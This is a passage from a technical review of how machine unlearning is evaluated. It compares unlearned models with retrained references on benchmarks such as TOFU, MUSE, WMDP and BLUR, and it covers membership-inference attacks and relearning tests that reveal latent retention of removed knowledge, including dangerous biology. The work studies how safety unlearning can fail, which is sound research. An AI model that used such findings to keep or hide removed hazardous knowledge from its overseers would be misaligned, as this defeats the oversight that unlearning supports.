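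Passages that contained only false facts reduced accuracy to 61.46%. When each passage also contained five true facts about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell to 44.45%, perhaps because the text was longer and more varied. Successful unlearning here would raise the score from about 44% to about 66%. Gradient ascent instead lowered it to 38.03%. NPO raised it to 63.91%, although it had no access to any document with the correct facts.

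Checking only whether the false answers were gone would miss most of this difference. Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the model had answered correctly before training on the false passages and incorrectly afterwards. When each passage contained four unrelated facts, gradient ascent removed the false answer in 88% of these cases and NPO in 94%. But gradient ascent restored the correct answer in only 21% and produced a new wrong answer in 66%, while NPO restored the correct answer in 73%.

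NPO had favourable conditions. The false passages were the last thing the model trained on, and training on them changed only a small set of added weights, which the unlearning methods then adjusted. Much of the correct knowledge may have survived in the original weights. In a harsher test, Rezaei and colleagues took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names in them with the names of five of the famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.28%, which remained the target, to 30.86%, and no method raised it above 32.41%.

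### Removing examples or removing a concept

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use an existing measure of memorisation to describe what retraining removes. For a training example i, with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ,

mem(i) = Pr[A(D) answers xᵢ with yᵢ] − Pr[A(D∖{i}) answers xᵢ with yᵢ].

The score compares models trained on the full dataset with models trained on the same dataset without example i. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score, because a model will call it a chair only if it trained on that example. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a low score, because a model can learn to recognise it from the other cats in the data.

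The same subtraction can measure the effect of a whole forget set. On TOFU's direct questions, the forget set adds 74.5 points to the leakage rate. In DUSK, it adds 78.6 points on facts found only in the forget set and 0.3 points on facts shared with the retained data. In RESTOR's worst case with mixed passages, it lowers the model's score by 21.4 points. Retraining removes this difference and leaves what the model would have known without the forget set.

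Triantafillou and colleagues call this *untraining*. They define it by the (ε, δ) condition given earlier, with the retrained model A(D∖F) as the reference. They propose to keep the word *unlearning* for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Let F* be all the training examples that show the behaviour, and let the forget set F be some representative examples from F*. Unlearning must then produce a model that is indistinguishable, in distribution, from A(D∖F*). Because the method receives only F, it must generalise from those examples to the rest of F*, much as ordinary learning does.

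The paper illustrates this with a dataset of simple shapes, in which the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because other stars are scarce. If the aim is to remove the whole concept "circle or star", the reference model is trained on no circles or stars, and the paper assumes that this model gets all of them wrong.

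When the model has memorised nothing in F, untraining should leave it almost unchanged, while removing the concept may require a large change. The two references are the same model only if F already contains every example of the concept. (The authors mention one other case, which they do not expect in practice.)

Triantafillou and colleagues classify handling deletion requests and removing mislabelled records or specific copyrighted passages as untraining. They classify removing dangerous knowledge, an artistic style or a hidden trigger as unlearning, along with repairing a model when the developer has found only some of the corrupted data. The paper cites earlier work in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically at such repairs.

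Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a given dataset, a goal Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, use the plainer terms "data-level" and "knowledge-level" unlearning.

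The distinction does not explain the leaks in TOFU, because the 20 forgotten authors appear nowhere outside their own questions. If the concept is "these authors", F and F* are identical, so both definitions give the same reference, which leaked on 95 questions. Kim and colleagues respond by giving up the retrained model as the goal. They instead require that, for every question, the probability of an answer that reveals a listed fact stays below a small limit, while the model's other abilities stay about the same. This criterion applies only to the model's answers, not to its training data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which reports on exact deletion in language models, likewise treats it as a separate question from changes in behaviour.

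### Deletion requests and dangerous knowledge

For a deletion request, the case for retraining without the listed examples is strong. If A(D∖F) still predicts the UK Biobank patient's illness correctly, it does so from patterns in other people's records, not from hers. The developer also doesn't have to decide where a concept ends, because the request lists the data to remove.

Asking for more than this can work against the patient. To make the model fail specifically on her, the developer would have to treat her differently from everyone else, which requires information about her. CURE, for example, stores the facts it must withhold so that it can check each answer against them. A developer who has promised to delete a medical record can hardly keep a copy for this purpose.

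Someone whose records were deleted might still object if the model correctly infers something about her. The TOFU stand-in stated a detail as personal as Hsiao Yun-Hwa's LGBTQ+ identity without having seen it. A developer could check whether the model gives the same answer when the question uses newly invented names. If it does, the answer reveals nothing about this author in particular. If the answer instead depends on real clues in other people's data, deleting her own records will not stop it. She would then need a rule about what the model may output, because her objection is to the inference.

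Retraining also does not guarantee privacy. Wu and Pang (2025) show in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that even exact retraining can leak the removed data when earlier and later versions of a model are both available.

When the target is dangerous knowledge, the aim is to prevent anyone from getting certain help from the model, whichever documents it learned from. The forget set is usually only a sample of the relevant text. Jia and colleagues call it a partial proxy, because similar information may remain elsewhere in the training data. A model could therefore match A(D∖F) perfectly and still explain how to make a weapon. With a public model, the developer may not know whether the forget set was in the training data. If it was not, A(D∖F) is the original model, and matching it perfectly would mean changing nothing.

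Removing all of F* is better but may not be enough. A capable model might work out the dangerous material from ordinary chemistry and biology, which would defeat the aim however carefully the developer filtered the data. For very general abilities, F* may not exist in any useful sense. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such abilities from their definition, giving the example of detecting edges in images, which a model can learn from many kinds of data.

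Jia and colleagues tested how far forgetting spreads beyond the forget set. They generated new text that a model could learn from the forget set but that did not closely resemble it, then applied seven common measures of unlearning to both. The two sets of scores differed clearly in 61.1% of cases, and mostly the new text seemed less forgotten. The researchers did not use a retrained model, which they considered too costly, so they cannot say how much of the remaining ability came from the forget set. A model retrained without a novel might handle fan fiction about it just as well, because it had learned from reviews and other fan fiction. Retraining would then have satisfied a data-level request but failed someone who wanted the model to lose the novel's whole world.

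*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports a method that reaches 0% accuracy on forgotten images in two datasets where retrained classifiers still get 38% and 63%. Zero is not necessarily the right target, though, because a score that low can itself be a sign of knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, CURE chose the right answer 0.08% of the time, far less often than guessing would, although 97% of its responses were one of the options offered. Avoiding the right answer this reliably requires knowledge of it, and a user who noticed the pattern could start ruling options out. RMU and NPO also scored below 2%, but more than nine in ten of their responses were not among the options.

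None of these systems behaves like a model that never learned the subject. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come much closer, scoring at about chance on the stricter version of the same test.

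## Comparing an unlearned model with the reference at one moment

Most studies compare the unlearned model with the reference once, right after unlearning and before either model is trained further. This *snapshot comparison* usually produces a single number. The measure determines whether that number is signed and, if so, what the sign means.

### The signed gap

The simplest measure is the difference between two test scores. If s is a model's score on questions about the forget set, then

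gap = s(unlearned model) − s(retrained reference).

The score can be accuracy or ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer. A gap of zero means the two models have the same average score. A positive gap means the unlearned model still does better on the forget set than a model that never trained on it, so some of its influence probably remains. A negative gap is over-forgetting, in which the unlearned model fails on questions it could have answered without ever seeing the forget set.

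On the news articles in MUSE, Lee and colleagues measured a ROUGE score of 63.9 for the original model and 33.1 for their stand-in reference. Gradient ascent and NPO both brought the score down to 0. That is 33.1 points below the reference, slightly further from it than the original model, which was 30.8 points above, but it is a success under the benchmark's criterion. Both unlearned models also scored 0 on questions about the retained articles, where the reference scored 55.0, so they had stopped giving useful answers about the news at all.

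The model unlearned with NPO and training on the retained articles kept too many facts from the articles it was meant to forget, but lost too much of their wording. Its gap from the reference was +21.5 on questions about those articles, and −19.6 when the researchers gave it the opening of one and compared its continuation with the real text.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, tested when a lower forget-set score brings a model closer to the reference. They fine-tuned models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, then used six unlearning methods at three learning rates (training step sizes) to produce 234 unlearned models. Each forget set had 100 questions, and their stand-in references still answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly. For each unlearned model, they added the sizes of its gaps on the forget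 and retain sets.

Among the 170 models that kept at least 70% accuracy on retained questions, those with lower accuracy on the forget set usually had a smaller total distance from the reference. Among the other 64, the relation was reversed. At the highest learning rate, training on random wrong answers produced the lowest forget-set accuracy of any method, which would rank it first by that measure alone, but it also produced the greatest distance from the reference.

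### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's main measure uses the probabilities that a model assigns to answers, and does not require the model to write any. For a question q, let ã be a paraphrase of the correct answer and let A be a set of similar but wrong answers. The *truth ratio* is

R = [average over a in A of P(a | q)^(1/|a|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. A ratio near zero means that the model strongly prefers the correct answer, and a ratio of 1 means that it has no preference. Above 1, it prefers the wrong ones.

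Suppose we ask the model what an author's father did for a living, and it assigns per-token probabilities of 0.40 to the correct answer and 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 to three wrong answers. The wrong answers average 0.06, so the truth ratio is 0.06/0.40 = 0.15.

*Forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference over the whole forget set. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forget set has five questions. The reference's ratios are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and the unlearned model's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 and 1.1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is based on the largest difference between the two models in the share of ratios at or below any one threshold. At 0.5, the share is two in five for the unlearned model and zero for the reference. No threshold gives a larger difference, so the test statistic D is 0.4.

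The test then converts D into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

for n questions. In the example, p ≈ 2 · exp(−5 × 0.16) ≈ 0.90.

Forget quality is this p-value, though some papers report its base-10 logarithm. A p-value of 1, or a logarithm of 0, means the test finds no difference between the two distributions. A p-value near 0, or a large negative logarithm, means they clearly differ. Forget quality doesn't show the direction of the difference, because too little forgetting and too much both lower it. Researchers have to look at the truth ratios to see the direction. In the example, the unlearned model's ratios are lower, so it still favours the correct answers more than the reference does.

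Five questions are too few to reveal even a large difference, so the p-value of 0.90 does not prove that the two models are equal. The same D of 0.4 would give a p-value of about 0.003 with the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, and below 10⁻²⁷ with the 400 in its largest. For p to fall below 0.05, D must exceed about 0.30 with 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 400. A method can therefore seem to work better just because the forget set is smaller. The test also ignores which question produced which ratio, so an unlearned model that knows only the first author could match a reference that happens to guess well only about the second.

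A useless model can still match the reference on the forget set. Maini and colleagues checked their measure by requiring that a model with random weights get a high p-value in this comparison, since neither it nor the reference has learned anything about the forgotten authors. Forget quality is therefore informative only alongside a measure of what the model can still do. TOFU's measure, *model utility*, is the harmonic mean of scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts, so it falls close to zero if any one of those scores does.

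The choice of correct answer also matters. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still answered, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When the researchers replaced TOFU's paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. (With 40 questions, the lowest possible base-10 logarithm is about −23, so the paper may have used a different scale from the one it describes.) A better score therefore need not mean more forgetting. But −5.03 is still a clear failure on the test, so the example does not show that such a model would pass.

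*Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports forget quality only in an appendix, on the grounds that it is highly sensitive and often too low to compare methods clearly.

### Privacy leakage

Someone who asks a developer to delete her data may also want nobody to be able to tell that the model ever trained on it. A *membership inference attack* tries to work this out from how familiar a text is to the model. Lee and colleagues ran such an attack on the forgotten articles and on similar held-out articles that none of their models had trained on. They summarised the result as an AUC, which in their convention is the probability that a random forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one. At 0.5 the attack cannot separate the two groups. For the original model, the AUC was almost 0, because nearly every forgotten article looked more familiar than the held-out ones. For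 the reference it was 0.47. MUSE's *privacy leakage* score is the relative difference from the reference, as a percentage:

PrivLeak = 100 × [AUC(unlearned model) − AUC(reference)] / AUC(reference).

A score of zero means that the attack does as well on the unlearned model as on the reference. A negative score means that the forgotten articles still look more like training data than they do with the reference. A positive score means that they look less like training data than they do with the reference, which can also reveal that someone removed them. With the reference's AUC at 0.47, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.30 would score −36, and one with an AUC of 0.60 would score +28. The original model scored −99.8. The signs would be reversed if an AUC of 1, rather than 0, meant a perfect attack.

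The formula uses the reference's own AUC because the correct value is not always 0.5. If the forgotten and held-out texts differ in subject or style, an attack may separate them even when the model was trained on neither.

Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5. On the news articles, plain gradient ascent came closest, with 5.2, although its model scored 0 on all the questions. A model this badly damaged may assign about equally low probabilities to all text, leaving little difference for the attack to detect.

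A weak attack can also produce a score near zero. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) removed all the photographs of one celebrity at a time from face-recognition models. For every method, the attack's average score was within 0.05 of its score on the reference, but the gaps in forget-set accuracy ranged from 0 to 89 percentage points. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) cite a model that passed the MUSE privacy test but failed it after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Quantization adds no information about the forget set, so the model must already have contained that information when it passed.

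### Similar scores in different models

Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 small models on the facts in a TOFU forget set, in various formats and wordings, and 30 on similar text without those facts. A good measure should score every model in the first group above every model in the second. ROUGE ordered 79% of the possible pairs correctly. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes a similar test of 13 measures on a model that handles images as well as text. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test separated the two groups best, but it was less robust than the truth ratio when the researchers quantized the models or trained them again.

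Cho and colleagues propose a measure, FADE, that does not need a list of correct answers. They draw 100 answers to each question from each model, then compute how much less probable each answer is under the other model:

FADE = E[log(p_ref(x) / p_unl(x))] for answers x from the reference + E[log(p_unl(x) / p_ref(x))] for answers x from the unlearned model.

A FADE of zero means that the two models give every answer the same probability, and larger values mean a greater difference. Apart from sampling error, FADE cannot be negative, so like forget quality it doesn't show the direction of the difference. Cho and colleagues also estimated the distance that randomness in training alone produces, since even a perfect method could not be expected to get closer to the reference than that. On TOFU, many of the unlearned models were further from the reference than the original model was, even as their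 forget quality improved.

Khan and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between accuracy and *activations*, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to an answer. Of the 170 models that still did well on retained questions, 132 were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original model was, but 159 were further from it in their activations. This does not necessarily mean that those models still hold the forgotten material, because a large change to a network can easily increase the distance unless it happens to be in the direction of the reference. It does show that most of these methods reached scores similar to those from retraining without reproducing its activations.

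### How much the result depends on the seed

A number called a seed fixes the random choices in training, so a different seed gives a different reference, with a somewhat different score. Changing the seed also gives a different original model, and the same unlearning method may work well on one original model and badly on another.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured these effects in image classifiers. They trained 75 original models from different seeds and then ran each unlearning method ten times on each of them, also with different seeds. This nested design separates the variance due to training, σ²_train, from the variance due to unlearning, σ²_unlearn. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

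(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I.

Many papers use a single original model and repeat only the unlearning. This increases J but leaves I at 1, so it cannot reduce the first term. Lanyon and colleagues estimated both variances for UNSIR, a method that damages what a model knows about a class of images and then repairs the rest. Their estimates were about 38.6 for training and 22.9 for unlearning, in squared percentage points of forget-set accuracy. By the formula, the average of ten unlearning runs on one original model has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for one run on each of ten original models. More runs on the single model would never bring the standard deviation below 6.2 points.

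The problem is worst for methods with no randomness of their own. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, always gives the same result from the same original model, and earlier papers ran it only once. In a corrected version of the code, results varied between original models with a standard deviation of about 21 points (a variance of about 455), although the researchers had not retuned the method's settings. Other methods varied far less. When the task was to remove a whole class, training the model on random labels for that class gave almost the same forget-set accuracy every time.

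Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B and five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, forget quality and model utility varied across seeds over nearly their full range. Each original model took about ten minutes to train, so there is little reason to use only one original model at this scale. In the image experiments, scores varied less among the retrained references than among the unlearned models. A study with many references but only one original model would therefore miss most of the variation.

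Andreou and colleagues report the gap over ten seeds, with a new original model and a new reference model for each. In one of their tests, the forget set was a random 0.1% of the photographs, or about 18 images, so each image accounts for more than five percentage points of forget-set accuracy. For Random Labels on ResNet18, a small image classifier, the gap in that accuracy averaged −48.9 points, with a standard deviation of 34.0. The seed also determined which photographs were in the forget set, so the spread reflects differences between forget sets as well as between models.

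Ten seeds are enough to show that Random Labels over-forgets here, since a 95% confidence interval for its average gap runs from about −73 to −25. Showing that a method matches the reference takes more seeds. Plain fine-tuning on the retained photographs had an average gap of only 2.8 points, but its standard deviation was 24.3, so the interval runs from about −15 to 20. A researcher who wants to claim a match should decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, then show that the whole interval lies inside that limit.

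The number of references a study needs depends on the gap it is meant to detect. Suppose that each seed gives one unlearned model and one reference, and that the gap between them has a standard deviation of s. For an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of g at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives roughly

7.85 × (s/g)² + 2

pairs of models. With s at 34 points, a gap of 49 points takes about 6 pairs, a gap of 20 takes 25, a gap of 10 takes 93 and a gap of 5 takes 365. If s were 5 points, ten pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 5. Larger forget sets are one way to reduce s, because each question or image then counts for less.

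### Changing the format of the questions

More seeds do not help if the test itself is misleading. Khan and colleagues found that the scoring rule alone could hide most of what a model had memorised. Some evaluations leave the answer options out of the prompt and accept any reply that contains the right letter. Under this rule, a model with no fine-tuning scored 87% on MMBench, a set of questions about images, and still scored 84% when marked against a wrong letter. The rule also shrank the gap between the original model and the reference from 18 points to 4, so there would appear to be almost nothing to unlearn.

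The order of the answer options also affects the gap between the original model and the reference. After LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, was fine-tuned on the MMBench forget questions, it got 99% of them right with the options in their original order, and the reference got 81%. When the researchers moved each option to a new position, the gap fell from 18 points to 5. On ScienceQA, a second set of questions, it fell from 18 to 7. Much of what the original model had learned apparently depended on the exact form of each question.

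Khan and colleagues therefore trained new versions of the original model and the reference on four different orders of every question. They used fewer passes, so each question came up about as often as before. The gap was now 14 points even in a reversed order that neither model had trained on. They then made 36 unlearned models. For each one, they took the forget questions it answered wrongly in the original order and counted how many it answered correctly in all the other orders. On ScienceQA, the share was 25% for the unlearned models and 6% for the reference. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted all of these questions as forgotten. On MMBench, the shares were 9% and 7%, which is no clear difference.

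The ScienceQA result depends on very few questions. The reference got 18 of the 100 forget questions wrong, so its 6% is a single question. For the earlier models, which had trained on only one order, the figures were 23% for the unlearned models and 17% (four questions out of 23) for the reference. The unlearned models' figure hardly changed between the two experiments, so the contrast appeared mainly because the reference's count fell from four to one, and each experiment had only one reference. However, at the two higher learning rates, every unlearning method had a larger share than the reference, between 7% and 38%.

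The two percentages also refer to different questions. The reference mostly fails on questions whose answers are hard to work out from the retained data. A model that has over-forgotten fails on easy questions too, and it may get those right in another order through general knowledge that the reference also has. A fairer test would use only the questions the reference gets wrong, and would involve training several references to see how much their results vary.

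## Continuing the training of both models

Most models are changed after unlearning, because developers fine-tune them for new tasks and anyone who can download the weights can train them further. Suppose an unlearned model and its reference each answer 33 of 100 questions about the forget set correctly, and both are then trained on the same collection of recipes. If the unlearned model now answers 60 correctly and the reference still answers 33, the extra 27 answers did not come from the recipes. The unlearned model's weights almost certainly still held that information after unlearning, even though its answers no longer showed it. A snapshot comparison could not have detected this *latent retention*.

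Researchers need the reference because continued training can also raise the score of a model that never saw the forget set, by teaching it related facts or improving its ability to answer questions. A researcher who saw only the rise from 33 to 60 would not know how much of it came from the forget set.

### How the test works

The researcher records both models' scores on the forget set, on the retain set and on a test of general ability. Both models then train on the same examples, in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. The researcher repeats the measurements at fixed steps, such as 10, 20, 50 and 100. If u₀ and uₜ are the unlearned model's forget-set scores before training and after t steps, and r₀ and rₜ are the reference's, then the *excess recovery* is

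(uₜ − u₀) − (rₜ − r₀).

In the recipe example it is 27 − 0 = 27 points.

Measuring only at the end can miss a fact that the model regains and then loses again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked an unlearned model to name another book by one of TOFU's fictional authors. After 15 steps of further training it gave a wrong title, after 30 steps the correct one (*Le Petit Sultan*), and after 48 steps a different wrong title.

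Unlearning often damages a model, and continued training may repair some of the damage, which improves the model's answers to questions of every kind. A rise in the forget-set score is less likely to come from such repair if the general scores stay flat. It also helps to train the original model on the same data, because its score is a reasonable upper limit for the unlearned model's.

Trying only one learning rate when continuing the training may not be enough. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they fine-tuned it to the same accuracy that the original model reached with fine-tuning. If they had tried only one setting, they might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was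 gone. But a researcher who picks the best setting for the unlearned model must do the same for the reference, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

### What the training data could teach

The meaning of a rise depends on what a clean model could have learned from the data. The table starts with the data that is least informative about the forget set.

| Training data | What the reference could learn about the forget set | What a rise in the unlearned model can show |
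|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | No facts, though it may get better at answering questions | Latent retention, if general ability has not risen too |
| The retain set | Little, because it has already trained on this | Latent retention, if the answers are hard to guess |
| Text on the same topic | Related facts that help it to infer some answers | Very little unless the reference trains on the same text |
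| Other facts from the forget set | The style of the answers, and anything the facts have in common | Latent retention, if the facts are truly independent |
| The forget set itself | The answers | Nothing by itself, though faster learning than the reference's suggests latent retention |

A flat score is weaker evidence than a rise, whichever data the researcher uses, because different data or a longer run might still have brought the knowledge back.

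### Unrelated text and the retain set

The biology scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed flat during training on Wikipedia articles, so these models are a good control for unrelated text.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) varied the relevance of the training text in BLUR, a set of tests for unlearned models. The least relevant text was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler. The table shows their results for gradient ascent. Each score is the percentage of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the later model's answer.

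| Forget set | After unlearning | After Lorem Ipsum | After less relevant text | After more relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 29.1 | 29.2 | 34.8 | 49.1 |
| WMDP (dangerous science) | 12.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| RWKU (200 famous people) | 18.3 | 15.8 | 27.5 | 28.6 |

The paper reports that relearning raised the score on every dataset, but training on Lorem Ipsum text lowered it on RWKU for all three unlearning methods compared. The "less relevant" text for RWKU was about car brands. That text can hardly have taught the model anything about the famous people, yet it raised the score almost as much as text about films and celebrities did.

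Either latent retention or repair could explain this. On WMDP, gradient ascent had left the model writing near-gibberish. Its answers had a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) of 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model's answers. Training on almost any normal English might restore ordinary sentences, which share some words with the original answers. BLUR's main results include no clean model, so they do not show how much overlap such a model would reach. Training a clean version of these pretrained models would take a great deal of compute. Training a stand-in for TOFU would take little, but BLUR leaves TOFU out of this test because it is hard to grade how relevant a text is to invented facts.

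Another problem is that BLUR trained on each text for one full pass, so models trained on longer texts took more steps (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*). When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score from any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as passages about Harry.

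Training on meaningless text does not help on every test, however. After Hu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a model, it answered 24.7% of WMDP's multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Further training on gibberish left its score at 25.1%, while training on relevant general knowledge raised it to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German.

The most informative results for the retain set come from an experiment on TOFU by Yoon and colleagues. They made a model unlearn ten authors and then tested whether it could still give an author's full name from details such as place and date of birth. They trained one copy of the unlearned model on other questions about the same authors, and another on questions that asked for full names in the same form but were about authors in the retain set.

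With all three unlearning methods, the retain-set questions brought back more of the forgotten names than the questions about the forgotten authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the retain-set questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence form matters more than a shared topic. They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the retain-set questions scored 0.45 for similarity to the test questions, and the questions about the forgotten authors scored 0.23.

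This result is more striking because only the questions about the forgotten authors could teach a model their names. One question asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and its answer is Kuwait City. The test then asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, so even a clean model could learn the answer from this training data. The retain-set questions contain none of the forgotten names, yet training on them brought back more of those names.

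Yoon and colleagues assume that a retrained model would ideally not produce the names after this training, but their main experiments do not test one. The assumption is reasonable for these questions, because an answer counts only if it contains the exact full name. It would be less safe for TOFU as a whole, since the stand-in that Kim and colleagues tested leaked on almost 24% of direct questions without any further training. Yoon and colleagues could add the missing control with little work by taking a stand-in fine-tuned on the other 190 authors, training it on the same retain-set questions and giving it the same test.

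As a remedy, the researchers also tried having GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, training on the retain-set questions no longer brought any names back. The model also kept more of its ability on the retained authors, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16.

### Text on the same topic

A rise in scores is hardest to interpret when the models are trained on text about the same topic, because a clean model may learn enough to work out some answers. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write general background on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions and remove any passage that answered them. They trained unlearned models on this background and asked them 70 questions without answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average score of a model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close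 to the original model's score.

The paper reports no clean control for this experiment, which would have to be a model pretrained without the dangerous material, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, and then trained on the same background. Some of the rise in scores is probably due to the model writing readable text again. On one virology question, for example, the unlearned model repeated a meaningless fragment and scored 1. After further training it scored 9, two points more than the original model.

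Hu and colleagues did run a clean control in their test of exact wording. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on eight paragraphs from a Harry Potter novel until it could recite them, then made it unlearn them. After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, further training on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the novel, brought back much of the wording. As the control, they trained the base model on the same facts. Its overlap with the novel's text went from 0.145 to 0.141, so the facts alone had not taught it the wording.

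This is strong evidence of latent retention, although the test has only 15 prompts. Background about Hermione Granger cannot teach a model a particular sentence from the novel. The base model is the right control and serves as the stand-in reference, because the eight paragraphs were the whole fine-tuning set and removing them leaves nothing to fine-tune on.

### Other facts from the forget set

Deeb and Roger designed a test whose answers the model should not be able to learn from the training data. They divide the forgotten facts into five groups, train the unlearned model on four of them (628 facts) and test it on the fifth (157 facts). The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out one from the others and the rest of the training data. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.

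They want to know whether the information has left the weights, which is a stricter standard than a low score. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original model's weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

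Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. They tested facts the model had learned in pretraining, including dates of twentieth-century events and questions from WMDP. Their *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after the further training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. It was above 88% for all three methods.

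That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a model guessing among four options would have a recovery rate of 31%. Even so, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

A clean control is necessary because, as Deeb and Roger state, training on four groups must not raise the score on the fifth for a model that has learned none of the facts. They checked this on a set of invented people with random birth years, using a model that had never trained on them. Its highest score after training on four groups was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

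They had no such control for the facts from pretraining, since it would require a model pretrained without those facts. The condition is easy to believe for the dates of unrelated events. It is less certain for WMDP, because a clean model might learn from the other four groups that the longest answer is often the right one.

On the invented birthdays, where the control exists, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, those two methods ended up at about the same level as the never-trained model. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

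Small faults in the data can change the outcome. In an earlier version of the birthday set, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and the forgotten information came back after unlearning. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of it no longer came back for the two methods with low rates.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can find knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half. The unlearning did not change the layers that had learned the birthdays, but accuracy still fell from 98% to 35%. Training on the other groups quickly raised it to 83%.

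Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on TOFU. They made Phi-1.5 unlearn ten authors, trained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the authors' other books. A model that had gone through 30 steps of unlearning succeeded in 40% of cases after 30 steps of further training, and in 20% after 60 steps. The base model scored 0% after training on the same questions.

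Here the base model differs from the retrained reference because it never trained on the 190 retained authors. A model that had trained on them would have learned the usual style of TOFU's book titles. That difference hardly matters for an exact title such as *Le Petit Sultan*, but it would matter if near misses counted. One relearned model answered "The Whispering Heart" when the correct title was *The Whisper of Hearts*, and a model trained on the retained authors might have produced the same phrase. Hu and colleagues rightly counted that answer as a failure.

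Their test on the name "Hermione Granger" is weaker. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, made it unlearn the material, and then trained it on passages from which they had removed every sentence with her name. The model could again name her when asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. But Llama-2 had probably learned this from web pages in pretraining, so the answer may not come from the fine-tuning data. Asking the base model the same questions would show whether it could already answer them.

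### The forget set itself

Training on the forget set teaches the answers directly, so any model's score will rise. Some researchers therefore measure how many steps a model needs to relearn the material. Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, the step count doesn't show whether the model had retained the facts or learned them again.

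The retrained reference can provide the baseline. If the unlearned model reaches a given accuracy in about 50 steps and the reference needs 500, the unlearned model had a large head start. If both need about 50, there is no sign of one. Methods like RepNoise can make a model slow to train even when it still has the knowledge, so the comparison has to allow for that.

### A conclusion drawn without the reference

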